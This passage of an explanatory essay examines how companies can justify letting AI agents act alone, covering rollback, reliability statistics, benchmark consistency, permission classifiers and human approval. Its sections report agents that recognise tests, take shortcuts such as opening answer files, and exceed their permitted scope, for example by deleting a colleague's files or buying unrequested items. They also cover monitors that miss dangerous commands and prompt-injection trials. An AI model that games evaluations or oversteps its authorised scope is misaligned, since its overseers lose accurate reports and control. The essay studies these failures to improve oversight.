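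Monitoring can still be easier to trust than a test before release, because noticing that sales have fallen is simpler than predicting whether a code change will reduce them. But many companies struggle with monitoring. In Dynatrace's survey, 51% of respondents named technical difficulties in managing and monitoring agents at scale as an obstacle, and 42% named limited real-time visibility.

Permissions need checking too. Anthropic warns in its guidance on trustworthy agents that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model if one of its tools has overly broad permissions or the surrounding software is badly configured.

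Companies may also assume that they can reverse an action even if they have never tried to. A newsletter from TinyFish argues that an undo function is not enough, because someone has to be available to use it. It adds that protective settings can change. By default, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, requires approval before a project's automated workflows run on an AI agent's changes, but administrators can turn that requirement off. The retailer could test its ten-minute estimate by timing how long it takes to restore a page on an ordinary night.

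A successful rollback does not undo all the harm. The most common reason for a rollback in Sinch's survey was that an agent had exposed customer data, and switching the agent off does not make that data private again.

Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is less reassuring than it looks, for a similar reason. Claude classified each action separately, but a job can involve hundreds. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the chance could be much lower for most jobs and much higher for a few. Long software tasks with many file edits also make up a large part of the sample, which may lower the overall percentage.

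### Comparison with people

People make mistakes too, so an agent with a weak test may still do better than the process it replaces. Suppose 3% of the changes the retailer's engineers write and release are faulty, compared with 2% of the agent's. Going back to the engineers because the agent's test misses faults would then leave customers worse off.

The retailer could make this comparison without trusting the test. It would need to count the production failures from each source, which works only if its monitoring finds them. It would also need to compare similar work, since engineers may keep the hardest changes for themselves. Even then, a year of small faults would provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

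Research on forecasting gives some general support for the comparison. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. But these algorithms were mostly formulas that combined a fixed set of facts to predict one outcome. Writing billing software is a much more open-ended task, so the 10% advantage may not carry over to an AI agent.

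### Algorithm aversion

If people underrate good automation, a company's distrust of its tests may be a poor guide to how much autonomy it should grant its AI systems. Kahn and colleagues give an example of underuse from 1988. By their account, the AEGIS combat system on the US warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

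Dietvorst and colleagues studied how such distrust develops. In their first experiment, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and had to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would count. Before choosing, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

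People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The same happened in other experiments, where participants predicted air passenger numbers or could bet on another person's forecasts instead of their own. Of the 741 participants across five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. In the passenger task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's errors consistently reduced confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors usually did not reduce confidence in that person.

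A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use a model if they had a little control over its forecasts. In one study, 288 people predicted school students' maths results. Of those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentile points, 76% chose to use it, compared with 32% of those who could not change them. Another experiment found that the amount of adjustment allowed hardly mattered. Offering staff some control could help a company introduce a good agent, but a token approval step could also make them comfortable with a bad one.

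Later work suggests that aversion is far from universal. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the advice less than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

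How much people rely on AI also depends on the task. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people relied more on algorithms as a task got harder. An analysis of more than 160 studies, described in MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not need a personal approach.

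Aversion also seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results from 76,142 people. It was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Some of the remaining aversion may have little effect on decisions. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both about equally often.

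These findings make it plausible that a few memorable failures lead some managers to distrust a test that catches most faults, as happened to team B's engineers. But Dietvorst and colleagues knew that their model was better than the participants, and a company with a doubtful test may not know this about its agent. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars use the term "aversion" only when the algorithm is recognisably the better option. By that definition, an engineer who doubts an unproven agent is not showing aversion. Algorithm aversion also cannot explain why companies grant autonomy, since it should lead them to grant less, especially after a failure.

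### Learning from real use

Some faults appear only when customers use a system, as Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. The retailer's 400 recorded cases, for example, cannot include a kind of dispute that no customer has raised yet. Deploying an agent on a small scale can therefore be worthwhile even if the company expects to lose money on the trial.

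Suppose the retailer is considering an agent that settles refund disputes, and thinks it is equally likely to save $100,000 a year or to cost $200,000 a year. Giving the agent every dispute would lose $50,000 a year on average. But the retailer could give it 5% of disputes for one month, which would save about $400 if the agent is good and cost about $800 if it is bad. If the trial shows which it is, the retailer can give a good agent every dispute for the other 11 months and drop a bad one. The average gain over the year would then be about $46,000.

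Many teams already learn this way. The Decoder reports that 75% of teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the study led by Melissa Pan, evaluated their agents without formal benchmarks. They relied instead on user feedback or A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one. An A/B test can also show whether an agent does better than the process it would replace.

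The refund trial is so valuable only because its results are clear within a month. A tax error might not appear until the end of the year. A company could also withdraw an agent without learning why it failed, as some companies in Sinch's survey did.

Customers also bear some of the harm from a trial, often without knowing they are part of one. The retailer could ask for volunteers or promise to refund anyone the agent overcharges. Neither measure would have helped the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, and no later improvement to the software could compensate her.

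### Permissions that spread

The argument from limited damage applies to particular tasks, but a company may extend a permission to riskier ones. If the website agent does well, the retailer might let it set prices too. An engineer can correct a wrong price in a minute, but hundreds of customers may already have placed orders that the retailer has to honour.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on operating software, which includes deploying it and changing its settings, rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. These figures suggest that evidence about an agent's work from one autumn may not cover what people use it for the next spring. They do not show that companies extended permissions carelessly, because a person took part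 in each session and the mix of users may have changed.

A company can make this kind of spread less likely by attaching permissions to actions rather than to agents. TinyFish notes that GitLab, another platform for storing code, bases its controls on whether an action reads, writes or deletes data. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* advises companies to begin with narrow tasks that they can roll back, and to widen autonomy only once their controls justify it. This advice makes the case for autonomy depend on evidence about the controls as well as the agent.

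### Organisations that fit this view

Companies that keep agents to narrow tasks fit this view well, though many of them have little or no autonomy-assurance gap to justify. In the Harvard Business Review survey reported by Fortune (2025), many respondents trusted agents only with such work. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers and found that use of agents had risen sharply but that most organisations still limited their autonomy (Salivio, 2026: *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

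The view is also plausible for some of the companies in VentureBeat's June survey that released low-risk software changes without review, since engineers can often restore an earlier version. But 34% of respondents allowed such releases, and only 23% ran live automated checks on whether their agents' answers were right, so at least 11% of respondents, or about a third of those allowing the releases, did so without such checks. Some may have had people inspect samples of the results instead. The others could not count on noticing wrong answers quickly, as they would need to for weak tests to be tolerable.

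The view applies poorly when agents can expose customer data, or when companies deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate them. Most executives in Economist Enterprise's survey said their companies were doing the latter. Those companies may have safeguards, but they are unlikely to have checked them thoroughly.

This view offers a simple explanation for the companies in VentureBeat's July survey that had suffered a failure and were moving faster to drop human review. They may have learned from it how much damage a failure does. If engineers had fixed it within minutes and few customers had noticed, giving agents more freedom could have been reasonable. If this explanation is right, the companies whose failures did the least damage should have moved fastest, but VentureBeat did not report how much damage the failures did or how long they lasted.

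August's retreat could likewise mean that failures had proved more expensive than companies expected. But Plumb notes that companies kept investing in tools to evaluate their agents even as they became more hesitant about unreviewed changes. Many apparently still wanted better tests and did not think rollback and monitoring made testing unnecessary.

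## Can testing supply the confidence that autonomy needs?

Companies that keep paying for better evaluations presumably expect a good enough one to justify letting an agent act alone. If they are right, the autonomy-assurance gap comes from too little work on testing, and more test cases and better scoring would close it. If no affordable test could give that much confidence, autonomy needs other support, such as proofs, records from real use or limits on what the agent can do. Whether testing can be enough depends largely on how rare failures have to be.

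### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds on its own, taking 50,000 actions a day. It tests the agent on 300 cases, and the agent passes them all. Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one case. If p is the same for every case and the results are independent, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. For n trials, the highest rate that remains is the one that satisfies:

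(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials the limit is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 500 failures a day at 50,000 actions. The retailer needs about 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, or five failures a day. If the agent fails once during testing, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000.

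The 1% figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. An agent that fails on average once in 200 cases would still have about a 22% chance of passing all 300.

For a target failure rate like 1 in 10,000, the gap could well exist because organisations haven't put enough effort into testing. If someone needs five minutes to work out the right answer to each case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours of work, which a large company can pay for. This reasoning doesn't apply to much rarer failures.

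### Failures that must be extremely rare

In their early-1990s paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

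Fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but testing it until it reaches the target can still take too long. Butler and Finelli estimated how long by extrapolating from the improvement seen in an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

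Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of test data, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total time spent on testing rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers cannot simply assume that the confidence they had before the fix still applies.

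Littlewood and Strigini also considered a person who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. That person should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

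Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it matched that of human drivers, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

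The retailer can tolerate a few wrong refunds a day, but the same limits would apply if its agent could also wipe the payment database. Suppose the retailer will accept a one-in-ten chance of a wipe in a year of about 18 million actions. The failure rate per action then has to be below about 1 in 170 million, and showing this would take about 520 million trials without a wipe. Denying the agent access to the database would be far cheaper.

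Testing can run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that for software receiving only one input a day, about 1.3 years of testing could bring their target within reach if each test took a tenth of a second. A company can likewise run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

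### Adding other evidence

Engineers know more about a system than its test results, including how they built it and what other checks it has passed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. An assessor starts with a "prior", which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. The assessor can then calculate how likely the agent is to meet the target, which is what most managers would want to know. The 95% confidence in the rule of three means only that an agent worse than the limit would rarely have completed the tests without a failure.

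Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might defend the statement "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million" but have no basis for dividing the other 10% among higher failure rates. Choosing a convenient mathematical curve to fill in the rest adds assumptions, and when there are few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

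For the refund agent, suppose the target is 1 in 10,000 and the engineers are 90% confident that the true rate is no more than one in a million. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly one in a million if they are right, and just above 1 in 10,000 if they are wrong. A much worse agent would be less of a problem, because it would soon fail a test. After n clean trials, the confidence that the agent meets its target is at least:

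0.9 × (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 trials. The number depends heavily on how confident the engineers were at the start:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most one in a million | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's example. A company with 90% prior confidence that its self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, it would need 476 million.

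Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simple safety systems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The retailer's equivalent might be a fixed rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment.

A good track record provides less support than companies might hope. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90% confidence in its ninth agent, the retailer would need to know that all eight earlier ones had met the one-in-a-million target.

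Engineers can sometimes argue that a small piece of conventional software has no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for self-driving cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is true of an agent built on a language model.

The benefit of a strong prior also disappears quickly if something goes wrong. In an example with one death, the conservative method required about 3.9 billion miles, three to four times as many as two common Bayesian methods required. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of Zhao's co-authors acknowledged that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

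### Tests unlike real use, and agents that change

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can vary considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose 2% of the retailer's refund requests involve gift cards, but none of the 300 test cases does. The agent could pass every test and still make 1,000 mistakes a day by getting every gift-card request wrong.

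The trials also have to be independent. If a language model produced the 300 cases by rewording 30 real disputes ten times each, the ten results for each dispute may be correlated. In the worst case, the retailer has only 30 independent trials, which support a limit of about 10% instead of 1%.

Updates weaken the evidence further. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a death. If its developers were certain that the second version was no worse, it would need no further road tests. If they were 99% confident, it would need about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million, more than the first version needed. The developers had strong grounds for thinking the first version was very safe, but only a weaker belief that the second was no worse.

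The retailer faces this problem whenever a supplier replaces the model behind its agent. A new model may do better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for using experience from before a change when there is little data from after it. These methods still need some justified belief about how the old and new versions compare.

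### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Language models vary their output, so an agent that passes a case today may fail it tomorrow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running agents built on 15 models five times on each task. The tasks included 165 questions from GAIA, a larger set that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other tasks came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds.

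An agent's developer might count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. For an agent that acts alone, it matters more whether it succeeds every time. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task in a set on any attempt. Over five attempts, it will solve 99.97% of the tasks at least once but only 33% of them every time. Another agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest would score 80% on both measures. The two agents have the same average accuracy, but a company can avoid giving the second one the tasks it fails.

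Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs, or fails on all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of runs and had an average consistency of 0.85. That average implies that the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for roughly 16% to 23% of tasks. A high consistency score does not by itself mean that an agent performs well, since the least accurate agent scored 0.80 mainly by repeatedly failing the same tasks.

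The researchers conclude that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. But whether the overall gain is small depends partly on the scale used. The combined reliability score runs from 0 to 1. The lowest-ranked agent scored 0.69 and the highest 0.87, so the highest fell short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the lowest. The comparison covers only models released by mid-2026.

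Other results from the study are more relevant to whether an agent can work alone. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, although recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

The agents were also poor at detecting their own failures. The most accurate agent's stated confidence was higher for a success than for a failure in only 54% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The retailer could not rely on such an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

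### Models that recognise tests

A larger test does not help if the agent behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the refund agent can tell that 270 of the 300 cases are tests and takes extra care with them. Only the other 30 passes are evidence of how it treats customers, so the limit is again about 10%, and the retailer would not know which 30 they were.

Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder because more models can now recognise when they are being tested, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They are concerned with severe risks from the most capable models. A model has less obvious reason to disguise how it handles a routine task such as refunds, but an agent can get a misleading score without disguising anything if it finds a shortcut.

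The Princeton researchers found several shortcuts when they audited their own GAIA tests. Each task's folder contained a file with the correct answer, which the agent could have opened. Some file paths included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers blocked these shortcuts before publishing their final results.

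They also found mistakes that made agents look worse than they were. A missing software component made the agent fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet. On another benchmark, covered in Princeton University's *HAL*, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better with different supporting software and corrected grading that the researchers declared the benchmark solved. An evaluation score therefore depends on the model, its supporting software and the grading, so a company that uses the same model with other software may get very different results.

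### Graders that share the agent's errors

The rule of three also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 recorded passes support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. No number of passes supports any limit on a kind of failure that the grader never detects.

Human-made answer keys can be wrong too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

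Using a second language model as the grader makes large tests affordable, but the same cases may be difficult for both the grader and the agent. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem long before language models existed. Engineers sometimes had separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping that when one failed the others would be right. Experiments showed that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

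Suppose 10% of refund cases are hard. The agent gets one in ten of the hard cases wrong and all of the easy ones right, so its overall failure rate is 1%. The grader misjudges half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so its overall error rate is 5%. If their errors were independent, the grader would miss 5% of the agent's failures, or one in every 2,000 cases. But the agent fails only on hard cases, so the grader misses half of its failures, or one in every 200 cases, ten times as many.

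The retailer could measure this by having people regrade a random sample of the cases the grader passed. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had broken safety rules, and they list the judge's reliability as a limitation of their study.

### Production data and formal proof

Some of these problems disappear once an agent is in use, because the cases it handles are representative of real use. At 50,000 actions a day, the refund agent would complete 30,000 in about 14 hours. Even if the retailer changed the agent every week, a week without failures would support an upper limit of about 1 in 117,000 on each version's failure rate. But this works only if someone notices the failures, and customers are affected by them in the meantime.

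Self-driving cars show how much production data can establish. Waymo says its driverless taxis had driven more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's calculation, they had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

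An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a smaller reduction in crashes overall. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the rarity of catastrophic crashes limits what the data can show about them. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's example, but their calculation assumes no deaths over that distance and a constant failure rate. Most of the evidence also came after the cars had begun carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the original decision to let them drive alone.

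A company that deploys a refund agent has an easier task in some ways than one testing a self-driving car, since its agent may do more in a day than a test team could check in a month. But the agent's errors can be harder to notice than a serious car crash, because a customer who receives $10 too little may never complain.

With formal proof, a programmer can sometimes show mathematically that software has a certain property for every possible input, rather than only for a tested sample. The retailer could not prove that its agent settles disputes fairly, because nobody can define fairness precisely enough. But it might be able to prove that the payment software never refunds more than the amount in the customer's payment record, whatever the agent requests.

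Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality, as Bloomfield also warns. If the payment record is wrong, the refund software can obey its proven rule and still pay out too much. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem then.

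Combining proof with testing can reduce the number of test cases needed. If the retailer proves that no refund can exceed the original payment, the worst remaining mistakes are much smaller, so it can accept a higher failure rate. A test of 30,000 cases, or even 3,000, may then be enough.

### Comparing test scores with later failures

The most direct way to find out whether evaluations can justify autonomy is to compare their scores with how the systems perform after release. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial experience of this with conventional software, where developers predicted reliability from carefully chosen test cases and then checked the predictions against later use.

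VentureBeat's surveys do not match AI agents' failures to their evaluation scores, so they cannot be used to compare the two. A useful study would record the failure rate that each evaluation predicted before release. After release, people who did not know the score would check a random sample of the agent's actions. Finding no failures in 3,000 actions would put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

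The study would also need versions with low scores. A company normally releases only the versions that pass, so it cannot see whether the ones it rejected would have done worse. It could run the rejected versions on copies of current cases, without letting them issue refunds, and have people judge the resulting decisions.

Companies with doubtful tests could close much of the gap by investing in better ones if high-scoring versions failed less often and the predicted failure rates held for new models and new kinds of customer, at least for failures common enough to measure. If the scores had little connection with later failures, running more cases of the same kind would make the scores more precise without giving a company any better reason to let the agent act alone.

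## Does human approval add assurance?

A company that doubts its tests can keep a person's approval as a second check, but this helps only if the person stops bad changes. Suppose the online retailer's evaluation passes 100 faulty billing changes a year. If engineers catch 60 of them at the approval step, dropping that step raises the number of faulty releases from 40 to 100. If they catch only 14, the number rises from 86 to 100. In that case, dropping approval widens the autonomy-assurance gap only slightly, because the agent was already close to acting alone even though records showed a person approving every change.

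### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

When Anthropic was deciding whether software could take over approvals in its coding agent, Claude Code, it measured how much people catch. In "auto mode", a classifier built on a language model, rather than the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version, in which routine steps such as reading files skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast filter that leans towards blocking gives a yes-or-no verdict, and a slower stage reasons about anything it flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it towards approval.

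Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

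The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

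Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to catch one dangerous command that the classifier missed.

The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If their errors had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and language models, just as an agent and its grader can both get hard refund cases wrong.

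Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This fits the research on how attention fades when problems are rare, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. Fatigue cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

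### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone does not show they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To judge its reviewers, a company has to know which actions they should have rejected, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

Users reject plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it starts, much more often, at a rate of 39%. Many of the rejected plans are probably unwanted rather than dangerous, so this figure does not measure how well people spot danger. But it suggests that people pay attention when asked for their own view of the job.

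Many users had stopped answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For these people, the classifier added a check where there had been none. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

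Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. It found harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

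Those percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto-mode ones. About six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would then have involved serious harm. Users also chose which mode to use. If they kept manual approval for work on live databases, manual sessions would have had more serious accidents even if users' approvals were as effective as the classifier.

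### Reasons for caution

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents work longer without interruption. It reports that, among its business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting). Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people stop reading constant prompts, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

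The testers had no stake in the code. An engineer working on the retailer's billing system knows which database holds real customers' records and would suffer if the agent deleted it. That engineer might read prompts more carefully, though long familiarity with the agent could have the opposite effect. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier designed to block destructive actions. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands this one blocked in the experiment.

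In tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged later, so they may include dangers that a person caught and the classifier missed.

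In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called that version "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice depends on people reviewing more carefully when the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

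An outside evaluation of prompt injection is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With only 72 distinct scenarios, the result may not rule out a success rate of up to about 4%. With the safeguards switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the classifier.

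### What the user knows and the classifier does not

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when the danger depended on limits the user hadn't stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the automated checker approves. Across such tasks, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that exceeded the permitted scope, while the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%.

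The checkers often had no way to know that an action was out of scope. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and piece of software the task covered. On the same actions, Claude Code missed 8% of the out-of-scope ones, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test, and wrongly blocked 2% of the permitted ones, down from 42%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

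Giving the checkers more powerful models did not reliably help. So a person can supply limits on the task that a better classifier may still lack, and can do so before work begins instead of at an approval prompt. The retailer's engineer could tell the agent to change only refund code and leave other teams' files alone. But Yang and colleagues derived their sentences about limits from the benchmark's correct answers, and real users will forget some limits or state them badly.

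People may also be reluctant to set limits in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved each action. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The last group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

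| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Average prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model allows or refers to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

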